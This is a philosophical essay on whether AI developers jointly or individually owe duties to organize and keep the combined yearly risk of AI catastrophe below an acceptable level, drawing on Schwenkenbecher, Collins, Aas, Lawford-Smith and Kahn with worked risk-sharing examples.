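On the larger question of whether to pause, pace or continue, and how much total risk to allow, AI developers are more like the rescuers who argued while the victim bled to death. Held's view implies that they ought to set up some way of deciding this together. That would not settle the matter in favour of the critics, since the developers might then decide to continue. But having no way to decide isn't neutral either, because the companies will carry on unless they agree on something else.

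A group that doesn't yet have a decision procedure would have difficulty choosing one. Petersson, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, notes that we can't solve this by looking at which procedures the members prefer, because we would then need a procedure for combining those preferences, and so on without end. For the rescuers this hardly matters, since almost any procedure would be better than arguing. AI companies have more at stake in the choice and could easily end up disputing it, because one vote per company would favour the small ones and votes in proportion to computing power would favour the large ones. If every decision had to be unanimous, any company that wanted to carry on could block the rest.

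A defender of Held can say that the developers need only adopt *some* acceptable procedure, just as the two people at the girder needed only to agree on a number. This is a good answer if there is at least one procedure that all the developers ought to accept rather than have none.

Held herself says that when a group should have organized, all its members may be responsible for not trying to organize it, even though none is responsible for failing to do what the organized group should have done. This brings her close to Stephanie Collins, who thinks the only duties in such cases are the members' own duties to help organize the group. The two views still differ when one developer proposes a fair procedure and the other four refuse. Collins would say that this developer has done its duty and the others have not. A defender of group duties who accepts Schmid's correction would agree, but would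 add that the five together have still failed to do what they should have done.

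## The view that developers hold the duty jointly

Defenders of group duties say that the five developers together can fail in a duty, but it is hard to see what "the five together" could be. If it is an entity distinct from the five companies, it has no office, no staff and no way to make decisions. Some philosophers therefore look for a middle view between Held's and the individualist's, in which the companies themselves hold the duty jointly.

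### One duty with several holders

Two people can lift a heavy table together without forming an organization. Schwenkenbecher (2013) argues in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* that people can have duties in the same way. If two people ought to perform a dance, they have that duty together, because neither can perform it alone and dancing doesn't turn them into a new agent.

Schwenkenbecher starts from two principles. Only agents can have duties, so an unorganized group can't have one. And ought implies can, so no single person has a duty to do what only several could do. She then imagines five passers-by who save the driver of a crashed car. Two keep other traffic away, one phones for help, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of them could have saved the driver alone, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody had a duty to save him. She concludes that the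 five had the duty jointly, because each of them is an agent and together they could do what it required.

Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, argues that individual duties to help don't cover everything we can blame bystanders for when they walk away from a beating. If each passer-by had only a duty to help, as an individualist would say, we could accuse each of them of not doing their part, but we couldn't accuse anyone of failing to save the victim, since nobody had a duty to do that. She also uses Bill Wringe's point that a joint duty can stay the same while the people who must carry it out change. If a sixth developer started training powerful models, the first five might have to cut their risks further, and a joint duty to keep the total under 1% would explain why. An individualist could also explain this as a response to new circumstances, so the advantage is modest.

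Schwenkenbecher gives a better argument in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*. Three people are standing by a table that takes two to lift, and a third would get in the way. They can't each have a duty to lift it, and there is no reason to pick one pair over another. She concludes that all three have a duty to ensure that two of them lift it and the other keeps clear. Similarly, the five developers would meet their limit if any three of them shut down, but no particular three have a duty to.

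Gunnar Björnsson calls such obligations essentially shared, and explains them by what people ought to care about. Roughly, he thinks someone ought to do something if caring as much as morality requires would normally lead them to do it. Several people share an obligation if caring that much would normally lead them to bring about the result together. In one of his examples, three people pollute a lake that none of them could save alone. His account makes joint duties somewhat less mysterious, because it explains them by how much each person should care and doesn't assume a group mind.

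But caring enough may not be sufficient. The two developers discussed earlier cared only about the total risk, and both could still end up racing. If they are making a mistake, it must be in how they reason.

### Asking what we should do

Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, contrasts two ways of thinking about such a choice. Developer A might reason that it should race if B races and be careful if B is careful, but then it can't decide until it knows what B will do. Alternatively, A could start with the results that the two can produce together. The total risk is lowest, at 0.4%, if both are careful, so A's part is to be careful. Schwenkenbecher calls the second approach we-reasoning. It begins with we-framing, which means counting what several agents can do only together as an option.

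The idea comes from work on a simple game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose A or B without communicating. They win a large prize if both choose A, a small one if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost everybody would choose A, but this is hard to explain with standard game theory, even if the players care only about what the pair wins. The reason is the same one that Regan's Whiff and Poof can get stuck. The choice is easy to explain if the players ask what they should do together.

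If each of Regan's agents assumes the other is equally likely to push or not, both push in his original case, but not after he changes one of the numbers. We-reasoners would start from the 10 they can reach together, so both would push in either version.

Schwenkenbecher's own example with buttons is less convincing. Two people in separate rooms each have a red button, and someone trapped under a log will go free if both press. She hopes most people will agree that both ought to press, though neither knows what the other will do. Most people probably will, but pressing alone does no harm, so an individualist can also say that each ought to press. The hard cases are those where doing one's part alone makes things worse.

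We-reasoning gives only limited guidance in those cases. Schwenkenbecher follows Christopher Woodard, who argues that a good pattern of action gives everyone in it a reason to do their part, even if the rest are unwilling. She treats the resulting obligation as pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and whether they do depends partly on how likely others are to contribute. A developer that is nearly certain its rival will race may therefore race too, just as an individualist would. But a we-reasoner must first treat its rival's willingness as something it might change. If two hikers could lift a tree off a third and one of them hesitates, most people think the other should urge them on. An individualist can also recommend urging, but only if it is likely enough to work.

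Blomberg and Petersson use a similar idea, team reasoning, to explain why it makes sense to give orders to a group with no leader. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* (Blomberg and Petersson, 2020), a house is on fire with two children in one room and a third child in another. Alessandro can break in and has time to reach only one room, but he will succeed only if Olivier brings his fire extinguisher to the same room. According to Blomberg and Petersson, it makes sense to shout "You must save the two children!" at the pair because each man can identify with the pair and ask what "we" should do. The people who owe the duty are then also the people one would address about it.

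It is less clear that anybody can identify with a group on demand. The economist Michael Bacharach, who developed a theory of team reasoning, thought that situations prompt people to do this, rather than people choosing to. Blomberg and Petersson compare it to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. You may not be able to see the duck just by deciding to, but you can see it by treating the left-hand side as the front of an animal. They suggest that a command can similarly prompt people to think as a group. If so, perhaps the pair doesn't really have a duty and it is merely useful to talk as if they did, a possibility Blomberg and Petersson leave open.

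This may be easier for companies than for people, because a company can do it without any sense of fellowship with its competitors. It can instruct its staff to begin certain safety decisions by asking what all the developers should do, and then to work out the company's own part.

### What members must believe about one another

Schwenkenbecher's 2014 paper takes its account of joint action from Philip Pettit and David Schweikard. On their account, people act jointly only if each intends that they do the thing together, intends to do their own part, believes that the others intend to do theirs, and intends to do their part because of that belief. They must also have a common belief that these conditions hold. AI companies that distrust each other don't meet this standard. But a joint duty requires only that they be able to act jointly, not that they already do. Otherwise rivals could escape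 every joint duty by continuing to distrust each other.

Schwenkenbecher's later work sets weaker conditions. Agents have joint ability if some combination of actions open to them would produce the result, those actions are possible together, and each agent can perform its own action with a view to combining it with the rest. Suppose two neighbours live on opposite shores of a protected lake, and the local council has told every household to keep dirty water out of it. Even if the neighbours never meet, each can keep their own waste out as a contribution to a clean lake, so on her view they have a joint duty to protect it.

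The last requirement rules out success by pure accident. Schwenkenbecher thinks that people in the industrial revolution had no joint ability to prevent global warming, even if they could have burned less coal, because they didn't know about the greenhouse effect and so couldn't have burned less as part of an effort to prevent it. AI developers can't use this excuse, because they know about the risks of AI.

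Developers may still not know how large the total risk is. On Schwenkenbecher's view, what agents ought to do depends on the evidence they would have if they had investigated conscientiously. She adds that other people need evidence too, and that someone who has it should often share it. A developer that conceals a worrying estimate of its own risk may therefore prevent its rivals from seeing that the total is too high. It could help create a joint duty by publishing the estimate, much as a hiker does by calling out to a companion who hasn't noticed the accident.

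Size and distance weaken joint duties because they make it harder to agree on a goal and to find out what others will do. In 2013 Schwenkenbecher denied that all human beings could have a joint duty to stop climate change or end poverty. She imagined five million people who each reduce their own emissions. They act jointly if they belong to a campaign and each relies on the others to contribute, but their reductions merely add up if they all act from private conviction. In the introduction to *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), she says that she now gives a qualified defence of joint duties held by very large groups. Vaccination is a favourable case because people can see what is needed and contribute without much organization.

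A handful of companies is certainly small enough, but it is harder to say whether their task is simple enough. According to Schwenkenbecher's summary, Felix Pinkert thinks that people have obligations together when one solution stands out and each of them can tell what to do (immediate joint ability), or when they could easily get into that position (mediate joint ability). The passengers in Held's subway car have immediate joint ability, since they only need to restrain the attacker. The five developers in the invented example come close, because their risks are identical and a cut to 0.2% each is the natural solution. Real developers have different risks and no agreed limit, so they have at most mediate joint ability, and only if they could settle these matters easily.

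Another reason for doubt is that car crashes and beatings are single emergencies, whereas the risk from AI returns every year. Schwenkenbecher thinks that people who repeatedly encounter violence acquire a duty to stop it each time, but that a general lack of public safety requires action above all by institutions. When several companies endanger the public year after year, the situation looks more like a general lack of safety than a single attack.

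### The five developers and Schwenkenbecher's conditions

Schwenkenbecher lists four conditions that are together enough for a joint duty, though she doesn't think all of them are necessary. Each is about what is true of every agent involved, provided the agent is conscientious.

The agent must first have reason to believe that the joint option is morally best. The five developers in the example easily meet this condition, because a total above 1% is unacceptable by stipulation and they can avoid it only together. For real developers it is the hardest condition to meet. Schwenkenbecher accepts that a joint duty can lapse when people reasonably disagree about which joint option is best and can't easily resolve the disagreement. If informed companies reasonably disagree about whether to pause, pace or continue, they have no joint duty to do any of these, though they could still have a joint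 duty to estimate their combined risk. But a company that has never looked seriously at the evidence can't claim that its disagreement is reasonable.

The agent must also have reason to consider the joint option. The developers have such a reason because they know of each other, know that they all add to the total risk, and can contact each other. A company would lack this reason only if it had grounds to think the others couldn't or wouldn't help. Even then, Schwenkenbecher says, it should first try to persuade them to help if the problem is serious enough.

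Next, the agent must have reason to work out its own part from the joint option, and be able to do so. Since the five developers are alike, each can infer that its part is to cut its risk from 0.5% to 0.2%.

Finally, the agent must have no overriding obligation and no undue burden, and must be jointly able with the others to do the task. Schwenkenbecher weighs each agent's sacrifice separately against the good at stake, so the developers can't add up their losses to show that the whole cut is too great a burden. If cutting to 0.2% would ruin one developer, it might be excused as long as the others could make up for it, which they could do by cutting to about 0.12% each. The developers are jointly able to do the task because the five cuts would bring the total just under 1%, no developer's cut prevents another's, and each can make its cut as part of a joint effort. This doesn't show whether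 real companies could do anything similar.

The five developers in the example therefore have a joint duty to meet the limit, and this gives each of them an individual duty. According to Schwenkenbecher, a member must contribute its share until it has reason to believe that the goal has been reached, or that others whose help is necessary won't contribute. Usually it must talk to them before it is entitled to believe they won't. If it could persuade them with reasonable effort, it must try.

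An individualist would already recommend a cut in this example, so the joint duty mainly adds a goal for the total risk. If four developers have cut to 0.2% and the fifth hasn't, the total is still 1.3%, so the joint duty gives the four a reason to keep pressing the fifth, even if their own conduct is faultless.

### Aas's duty to be ready

Holly Lawford-Smith proposed that members of a group with an obligation must do their part unless they reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas thinks this is too demanding. In Aas's example, the bodyguards could kill Caligula only by acting together. None of them can tell whether the others would join in, so none can reasonably believe that too few would. Lawford-Smith's proposal would therefore require each guard to act, but Aas thinks none of them has to strike first.

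Relaxing the rule so that uncertainty counts as an excuse would make it too lenient. Suppose some guards merely seem decent and would lose their nerve once an attempt began. They are as uncertain about the others as the decent guards are, but they have done something wrong, because they wouldn't help even if they were sure of everyone else. Aas concludes that a member who doesn't act escapes blame only if it both reasonably doubts that the others will act and is ready to act if that doubt goes away.

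He then reduces this to a single duty to be prepared to do one's part once sufficiently sure that the others will do theirs. A member that is prepared, sure of the others and able to act will act. So a prepared member that hasn't acted must be either unsure or unable, and neither is a breach of the duty.

To find out whether a group has an obligation in the first place, Aas reasons from its members' obligations. He conjectures that a group is obligated to do something if and only if its members are obligated to be ready in this way and their readiness would make the group likely enough to do it. In his example, beachgoers could save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. They might have no obligation to do so because sharks make it too dangerous to ask anyone to be ready, because too few of them can swim, or because they share no language and couldn't coordinate even if all were willing.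 If none of these obstacles exists, Aas sees no good reason to deny the obligation.

Aas differs from Schwenkenbecher about who has the duty. He holds that the beachgoers are obligated as a group, and that the group is in a minimal sense an agent, since it can try to save the swimmer and succeed. But this agency amounts to little more than a fact about what the members would do if they were all ready to act, so the two accounts differ little when applied to the developers.

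Aas's test raises three questions about the developers, the first being whether each can be ready to do its part. A company can adopt a policy of cutting its risk to 0.2% if the other four do the same. But Aas suggests that internal politics may have left the great powers of the 1930s unable to do their part against Germany, in which case their failure was very bad but not wrong. A laboratory whose investors would remove any chief executive who slowed down might offer the same excuse, though it would have to explain why it took their money on those terms.

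Each developer must also have enough reason, given its other commitments, to be ready to cut its risk if the others do. This depends on how much it would lose by cutting *when the others also cut*, which is much less than it would lose by cutting alone, because no rival would be left to take its customers. Fear of falling behind can excuse a developer from going first, but not from being ready to cut with the others.

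Readiness on all sides may not lead to action, because if every developer says only "we will cut if the others do", they could all be sincere and none would ever cut. To break this deadlock, Robert Goodin suggested a stronger commitment: "I will if you will and I will (if you will if I will)". Suppose developer A makes this commitment. Developer B's promise to cut if A does meets the condition in its second half, so A must cut, and then B must cut too. Schwenkenbecher accepted this solution in 2013, but by 2019 she doubted that it helps people who can't find out what the others would do. AI companies can avoid that problem by asking each other.

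Aas thinks readiness also involves removing obstacles to joint action where possible. He considers German army officers who might have overthrown Hitler if they could have told each other they were willing. Suppose part of what stopped them was a code of honour that forbade lying to the secret police. If they could have given up the code, they were ready to act only if they were also ready to give it up.

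Each of the five developers therefore owes readiness at all times and its share of the cut at some of them. The accounts differ over when:

| What a developer reasonably believes | What it owes according to Schwenkenbecher | What it owes according to Aas |
|---|---|---|
| The other four will cut | A cut to 0.2% | A cut to 0.2% |
| They might cut | Work towards a joint cut, including finding out whether they will | Readiness to cut, and help in removing obstacles |
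| They will refuse | Whatever useful steps it can take alone | Readiness to cut if they change their minds |

Aas holds that how sure a member must be that others will join depends on what would happen if it acted alone. In the five-developer example, one developer's cut lowers the total risk even if no other developer makes one, so it has little reason to wait. In the two-developer example, a developer that is careful while the other races raises the total risk, so a developer that can't tell what its rival will do may owe only readiness to act.

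### Who cuts by how much

These results depend on the five developers being identical. Schulz (2023) argues in *So What's My Part?* that a collective duty usually doesn't settle what any member has to do. If ten guests together have a claim to a whole birthday cake, it doesn't follow that each may take a tenth. We also need a premise about how to divide the cake, which Schulz calls a distributive scheme. He observes that philosophers tend to use examples where the contributions are clear from the start, such as Björnsson's lake polluters or the hikers lifting a tree.

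With developers of different sizes they are not clear. Suppose one large developer runs a risk of 1.1% a year and four small ones run 0.35% each, so that the total is again about 2.5%. They could all come down to the same level, or they could all cut by the same percentage:

| | Risk now | Everyone at the same level | Everyone cuts by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large developer | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.44% |
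| Each small developer | 0.35% | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Total | about 2.5% | just under 1% | just under 1% |

Both schemes meet the limit, and there are reasons to favor each. The large developer will probably prefer equal percentages and the small ones equal levels. If each follows the scheme it prefers, the large one stops at 0.44%, the small ones stop at 0.2%, and the total is about 1.2%, even though every developer could sincerely believe that it had done its share.

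Schwenkenbecher has a partial answer. She thinks that shares should depend on what each member is able to contribute, and that the members best placed to start joint action have the strictest duty to do so. This is plausible for rescuers but less obviously right for companies that create the danger themselves. The large developer causes over two-fifths of the risk, and that seems relevant whether or not it can cut risk more easily than the others.

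Her more general answer is that the developers have to arrange among themselves who will cut by how much, just as the three people with the table that only two can lift have to arrange who will lift it. Schulz objects that duties of this sort only require people to work out their individual duties, and leave open what those are. He is right that such duties don't determine the shares. But they do forbid a developer to pick the scheme that suits it and consider the matter closed.

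Schulz points out that organizations need distributive schemes too. When a student society ought to hold a protest, someone must get the permit and someone must paint the banner. The society can at least assign these jobs at a meeting, but the developers have no such meeting.

Aas concedes that his theory doesn't tell us who should be ready to do what. This matters more than he suggests, because he thinks a group is obligated only if its members' readiness would probably lead to success. Five developers that are each ready to follow their favourite scheme would end up at 1.2%, so by his test they would have no obligation to meet the limit. He can avoid this result by extending what he says about the German officers. If the developers can meet the limit only by first agreeing on shares, then being ready to meet it includes being ready to agree on shares, even ones that none of them would have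 chosen. A developer that promises to slow down if everyone else does, but rejects every division of the cut except its own, is not ready in this sense.

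## The view that each developer has a duty to help organize the group

Developers of different sizes can each do what they sincerely consider their share and still together exceed the acceptable level of risk, because nobody has settled what the shares are. On Stephanie Collins's view, each developer should first help create a group that can settle them. That group would then have the duty to keep the total risk acceptable.

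### From a missing agent to a duty to organize

Collins argues for this view in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). She starts from the same two principles as Schwenkenbecher, that only agents can have duties and that duties imply ability. It follows that neither the five developers as a group nor any one of them has a duty to keep the total under 1%.

Suppose that only an organized group could do what is needed, and that no such group exists. It seems to follow that nobody has a duty to do it. Schwenkenbecher avoids this conclusion by letting several agents hold one duty jointly. Collins accepts it, but argues that each individual can still have a duty to take steps towards forming a group agent, because each can take those steps. Collins calls this a collectivisation duty. Once the group agent exists, it acquires the duty to act.

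So each of the five developers starts with its own duty to organize. The duty to keep the total risk under 1% begins only once the new body exists.

Defenders of group duties reject the premise that only agents can have duties. An organized group is also probably unnecessary here, because five identical developers could each cut their risk to 0.2% without organizing. Collins has since allowed for such cases. In *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, she treats the duty to organize as one kind of "coordination duty". People have this duty when forming a group agent is the best way to get a result, but when they need only act in response to one another, they have "responsiveness duties" instead.

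Real developers would probably have to organize. Even in the simple example, where each of the five companies cuts its risk to 0.2%, the total would exceed 1% if one company's risk rose to 0.25%. Somebody has to notice the increase and decide which company will make up for it, and decide again when a sixth company enters. Five companies watching one another might manage this for a while, but a standing body would do it better.

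### When a member must help, and how much it must do

According to Björnsson's *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Collins's book limits the duty to important outcomes that the members can produce together and are best placed to produce. Roughly, they can produce an outcome if each can contribute and if, once enough of them did so, each would play its part in a pattern of behaviour that reliably secures the outcome.

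A member must then get the others to respond to the reasons they have. In a small emergency this may take only a moment, since one person can suggest a plan and the rest can agree. More generally, each member must do what it can, without undue burden, to give the others good reason to believe that it will do its part if they do theirs.

Collins doesn't say in the book what a reasonable cost is. In her reply to critics, which is also called *Group Duties*, she says that perhaps no cost is reasonable if the others are utterly unwilling. She still thinks that a member should signal its willingness if doing so has no cost, because the others will then know that the failure is theirs alone. The chance of success therefore seems to matter mainly because it limits how much effort morality can demand.

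The philosopher Frank Hindriks defends a similar duty and is more explicit about the prospect of success it requires. In *The Duty to Join Forces* (2019), he argues that people who can't prevent a harm alone often have a duty to approach others, convince them to contribute, and then make a coordinated effort with them. They can do this without becoming a group agent. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, he adds that the prospect of success must be good enough and that the individual must be able to improve it by an appropriate amount, for example by getting others to contribute.

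Helping to organize the group can do a good deal to lower the total risk. Suppose that by approaching the others, one of the five developers could add ten percentage points to the chance that all five cut their individual risks to 0.2%. That would lower the expected total risk by about 0.15 points, as much as if the developer had cut its own risk from 0.5% to 0.35%. The developer would probably give up much less by approaching the others than by making that cut.

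### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

What a member must do also depends on the group it belongs to. *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of Collins's book, sorts all groups into three kinds:

| Kind of group | What its members have in common | Does the group itself have duties? | What each member must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Neither a shared goal they would work on together nor a way of deciding | No | Take the steps that would help most, given how the others are likely to respond |
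| Coalition | A shared goal, but no way of deciding | No | Presume that the others will do their part in the best plan, and do its own |
| Collective | A procedure for deciding as a group | Yes | Use its role in the group to help the group do its duty |

A collective is a group agent that can take moral considerations into account. Its members must be committed, at least tacitly, to abide by its decisions. Those decisions must be based on the members' input but be more than a list of what each member has decided for itself. When members carry out a decision, they must be acting as part of the group.

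Collins intends the conditions for being a collective to be easy to satisfy. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch are a collective. They may settle on pizza when none of them wants it, because each is trying to please the others. Companies that conspire to fix prices can also be a collective, so being rivals doesn't prevent AI developers from becoming one.

A coalition is a group whose members openly share a goal and are each disposed to work with the others towards it. Environmentalists are an example. The goal has to be strictly the same. Two tennis players who each want to win their match don't share a goal, because each wants a different player to win. Bankers aren't a coalition either if each wants only their own bank to survive. Similarly, AI companies don't form a coalition just because each wants to be first with the most capable model.

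AI companies might be a coalition around avoiding catastrophe. Collins points out that everyone in a café shares the goal that no bomb goes off there, although hardly anyone is thinking about it. AI companies presumably share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe in the same tacit way. It is less clear that each is disposed to work with the others towards that goal.

Any group that is neither a coalition nor a collective is a combination. Collins's example is the international community. In 2012 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, said it had a duty to help Syria find peace. She thinks this is strictly a mistake, because the international community can't have duties. Read charitably, it means that each state had a duty to take steps towards peace. On the same reading, "The developers ought to keep the risk down" means that each developer ought to take steps, in response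 to the others, towards an acceptable total. This duty goes beyond managing its own risk but falls short of a duty the five hold together.

The example of the two developers that care only about the total risk shows why the kind of group matters. If they form a coalition, A should presume that B will do its part in the best plan, which is for both to be careful. B reasons the same way, so both are careful and the total risk is 0.4%. If they are a combination, A isn't entitled to presume this. If A has good evidence that B will race, being careful would only raise the total risk, so A should first try to change B's mind.

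Collins says that members of a coalition use "coalition-reasoning", which, unlike we-reasoning, doesn't require anybody to adopt the group's point of view. The philosopher Olle Blomberg doubts that sharing a goal is enough to give people evidence that the others will do their part. Collins replies that people also need a common belief about which plan is best, and that relying on this belief is no more mysterious than adopting the group's point of view.

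A coalition can also form around a goal that has nothing to do with safety. Suppose the five developers all want AI to advance quickly, whoever advances it. On Collins's account, each should presume that the others will keep pursuing that goal, and then do the best it can for safety. This could go badly wrong if all five came to want a slower pace while each presumed that the other four didn't. Collins recognizes this possibility, calling it a kind of "pluralistic ignorance", in which everybody is mistaken about what everybody else wants.

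### The riders and the fallen friend

Schwenkenbecher (2020) objects in *The Epistemology of Group Duties* that which of Collins's three kinds a group belongs to matters less than what its members know. She describes a trail ride on which her friend Jane fell off her horse. The third rider, Alice, took the horses while Schwenkenbecher attended to Jane and called an ambulance. A passing cyclist later helped the paramedics carry the stretcher.

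If the two riders had divided the work by exchanging glances, they would have been a coalition in Collins's terms, and each would have had only her own duty. But Schwenkenbecher told Alice to look after the horses, and Alice did, which makes them a collective with a further duty as a group to help Jane. Schwenkenbecher finds it hard to believe that a few words could make such a moral difference. She thinks the riders' duties depended on what each knew about the accident and the other's willingness to help. The cyclist also seems to have worked out his part from what everyone could do together, although he began as a stranger to the group.

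Collins answers that we must establish who the agents are before we ask what they know, since a group may be one of them. She denies that talking is enough to make a collective, because the members must also be committed to abiding by the result. In her view, the cyclist joined a coalition as soon as he knew about the accident and shared the goal of helping Jane. Members of a collective have to use its procedure, whether a conversation or a vote, while members of a coalition can go straight to their part in the best plan.

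This hardly matters for the riders, who would do the same things either way. It matters much more for the large developer and the four small ones, which disagree about how to divide the cut and miss the limit if each follows the plan it thinks best. If all five have committed to deciding by majority vote and the small ones win, the large developer has a duty to cut its risk to 0.2%, even if it still thinks 0.44% would be fairer.

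Commitment makes a difference that knowledge alone doesn't explain. Schwenkenbecher could say that the vote changes what everybody knows by telling them which plan the others will follow, but a straw poll would tell them as much about one another's preferences without binding anybody. Her objection works better against the line between combinations and coalitions. She points out that two strangers on a beach can cross that line with a single concerned look, which changes only what each knows about the other.

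### Better members or better groups

Holly Lawford-Smith agrees with Collins that unorganized groups can't have obligations. In *What 'We'?* (2015), she imagines that you and two friends come across a broken-down car that takes three people to push. Your friends dislike the driver and refuse to help. In her view, you have no obligation to push alone, although you should push if they do.

She allows that we can sometimes treat a demand on a group as a demand on every member. We can do so when a single defector would spoil the result, as when a supermarket will ban plastic bags only if no customer complains, or when every contribution does some good, as with donations for malaria nets. The five identical developers are like the donors as long as their rivals' risks stay fixed, because each cut lowers the total whatever the others do. In the two-developer example, being careful alone makes things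 worse, so neither developer can work out what to do just from "the developers ought to be careful".

For the harder cases, Lawford-Smith proposes two remedies. One is to make the members more responsive, so that they notice what they could do together and adapt their actions to what others do. She imagines prisoners in a labour camp who can't communicate but would all die for one another's freedom. A single act of defiance could set off an uprising, because everybody would know what to do next. A responsive AI company might similarly delay a release when a rival delays one for safety reasons, instead of using the time to get ahead.

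This works only if people share an aim and know their roles. When the roles are complicated, Lawford-Smith prefers the other remedy, building groups that can assign them. Somebody has to propose common goals and a procedure for assigning tasks, at least two members have to let these influence their decisions, and somebody has to assign the tasks. She doesn't think this is particularly hard. To bring it about, people should signal that they will co-operate if others do, persuade those who hold back, and act once enough of them are willing.

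By this standard, two of the five developers could form a group before the other three joined, but they couldn't meet the limit, because the total risk would still be about 1.5% even if both stopped. Lawford-Smith's conditions are also rather lenient. A member can meet them by taking the group's decision into account and then putting a more important project of its own first, and a company might always find one. Collins asks for more, because she requires members to treat the group's decisions as settling what to do unless something overrides them.

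Lawford-Smith admits that her practical advice overlaps with that of Bill Wringe, who thinks that unorganized groups do have obligations. Both say that members should co-ordinate, but Wringe derives this from the group's obligations, while Lawford-Smith and Collins derive it from the good that the group could do if it were organized.

### Duties of those who create the danger

If the duty to organize comes from being able to help, it is hard to see why AI developers should have it more than anyone else with influence over them, such as large investors. The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2018) bases the duty on likely contribution to injustice instead. In *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics*, she argues that people who are likely to contribute to a future injustice have a duty to take precautions now. As a precaution, she recommends working with others towards forming a group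 that can end the injustice.

Kahn writes about structural injustice, which arises from ordinary behaviour under unjust rules and customs, often with colonial origins. Individuals may be unable to avoid contributing to it, so Kahn doesn't blame people merely for contributing, but she does blame those who make no serious effort to organize. She had already applied the same idea to overused common resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an essentially aggregative harm* (2014).

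Kahn's argument fits AI developers better than the beach and subway cases do, because it explains why the duty falls on the companies that create the danger. Oddly, though, if one of the five developers shut down and the total risk stayed at about 2%, that company would have no duty under Kahn's argument to organize the other four, because it would no longer be a likely contributor. Collins's argument would still apply if the company could help without an unreasonable burden.

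*Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn 2023) extends the argument to a wider class of harms, which result from many people's uncoordinated acts and are worse than the sum of the wrongful harm attributable to each act alone. Some of these harms begin when the contributions pass a threshold, as when emissions push the climate past a tipping point. Others arise when several different factors combine, as in the case where one company's AI system finds the missing ability in another group's open-source algorithm.

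An ordinary AI catastrophe doesn't fit the definition so neatly. If one developer's model helps somebody build a biological weapon, then of the five developers, only that one caused the harm. But the five together produce an excessive total *risk*, which does fit the definition, provided that a 0.5% risk would be permissible by itself. If running a 0.5% risk is already wrong, Kahn's argument isn't needed, because each developer should stop running it.

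Kahn thinks that organizing is sometimes not enough. When serious harm is close and a solution will take too long to set up, people also have a duty of restraint, which requires them to hold back from contributing if this could help prevent the harm. The five developers could all exercise restraint while they negotiate, since each one's cut lowers the total risk. The two developers face a harder case, because A's restraint would help only if B held back too.

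### Must the five developers organize?

The five developers in the example meet most of Collins's conditions. The outcome is important enough, and they can bring it about together. Proposing a meeting and sending people to it would be a very small burden for each of them.

The remaining condition, that the developers be best placed to deal with the risk, is harder to meet. They could object that a government would do it better, since a regulator can bind all five, including any that would rather not take part, and has no commercial interest in a generous limit. But according to Collins's book, as quoted by Schwenkenbecher, people have to organize only if no other group *will* do the job in a better way, so a regulator that could do it but doesn't is no excuse. If a government was about to act, the developers would have less reason to set up their own body and more reason to help the government.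 Their duty to organize might then become a duty to support a regulator. Kahn's version of the duty allows for this directly, since it is a duty to work towards effective governing bodies of whatever kind.

If the five do set up a body with a procedure that binds them, that body has a duty to keep the total risk under 1%. Collins says that if the riders already had a way of deciding together, their group's duty to help began when Jane fell, not when somebody started the discussion. Likewise, a standing body of developers would have a duty to act as soon as the total rose too high, even if it hadn't yet met. Each company would owe its share of the work, including doing whatever it could to bring the matter to a vote.

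A company might try to escape its duties by leaving the group. Wringe objects that on Collins's account, a member stops being a member, and loses the duties of membership, once it is no longer committed to the group's decisions. He says that a duty that can be escaped this way isn't much of a duty. Collins agrees that this is a fair concern but replies that someone who leaves may still have ordinary duties, such as to rejoin or to keep working towards the same result alone. This is plausible for AI developers, because the original reasons for organizing would apply again as soon as a company left.

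### When everybody tries and no group forms

All five developers might negotiate sincerely and still fail to reach an agreement. Lawford-Smith concedes that this can happen, because willing people may disagree about their aims, who does what, or who should lead. For example, several bystanders might be ready to stop an assault, but none is willing to stand closest to the attacker. She thinks a duty to be more flexible wouldn't solve this, partly because people who would all go along with anything would get nothing done either.

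It seems to follow that each developer has done its duty, no group exists that could have a duty, and the total risk is still 2.5%. Lawford-Smith accepts this, and says we can regret the resulting harm but can't call it avoidable, since no agent had control over it. She admits that this is unsatisfying but doesn't think that justifies saying something false.

Failed talks don't prove that every company did its duty, though. The duties in *The Tripartite Model* are objective: they depend on the facts, not on what an agent believes. Someone who reasonably mistakes poison for gin and pours it into a friend's glass breaches a duty without deserving blame. Similarly, one of the five companies might have been able, without too great a sacrifice, to make a proposal that would have succeeded, but not have been in a position to know it. That company may have breached its duty to organize even if nobody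 can blame it.

Companies can also fail to try in less forgivable ways. If they disagree about how to divide the cut, they could vote, ask an outsider to decide, or toss a coin. A company that refuses all of these has not done what it could to form a group, even if it attends the meetings.

That leaves cases where honest negotiations take too long. If five developers talked for two years while each ran a 0.5% annual risk, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 4.9%, compared with about 2% if they had cut to 0.2% at the start. None of them would violate a duty to organize just by doing this, but a developer would violate Kahn's duty of restraint, at least if it could have made its cut during the talks without causing its rivals to take more risk.

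### Organizing by gesture

A duty to organize can also look too easy to fulfil. Lawford-Smith says that people may be able to signal willingness just by nodding or adding their names to an online forum. She sees this as an advantage, because people have few excuses for not doing something so easy. She is probably right about bystanders at an accident, since a stranger who nods has little reason to mislead anyone.

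On Collins's account, a developer has to make it reasonable for the others to believe that it will do its part. Announcing that it would slow down if the others did gives its competitors little evidence of this, because a developer with no intention of slowing down could make the same announcement. If a developer could easily let outsiders check its safety work but only issues a statement, it hasn't met Collins's standard.

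However, the more convincing steps are often more expensive, and a company can always say that they exceed reasonable cost. Since Collins doesn't define reasonable cost, her account doesn't settle whether the company is right. Kahn's argument helps somewhat, because the developers contribute to the danger. A passer-by could fairly refuse to spend a year and a large sum of money organizing strangers, but that refusal is much harder to justify for a company that makes money from the work that creates the risk.

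## Must whoever owes a duty be able to decide?

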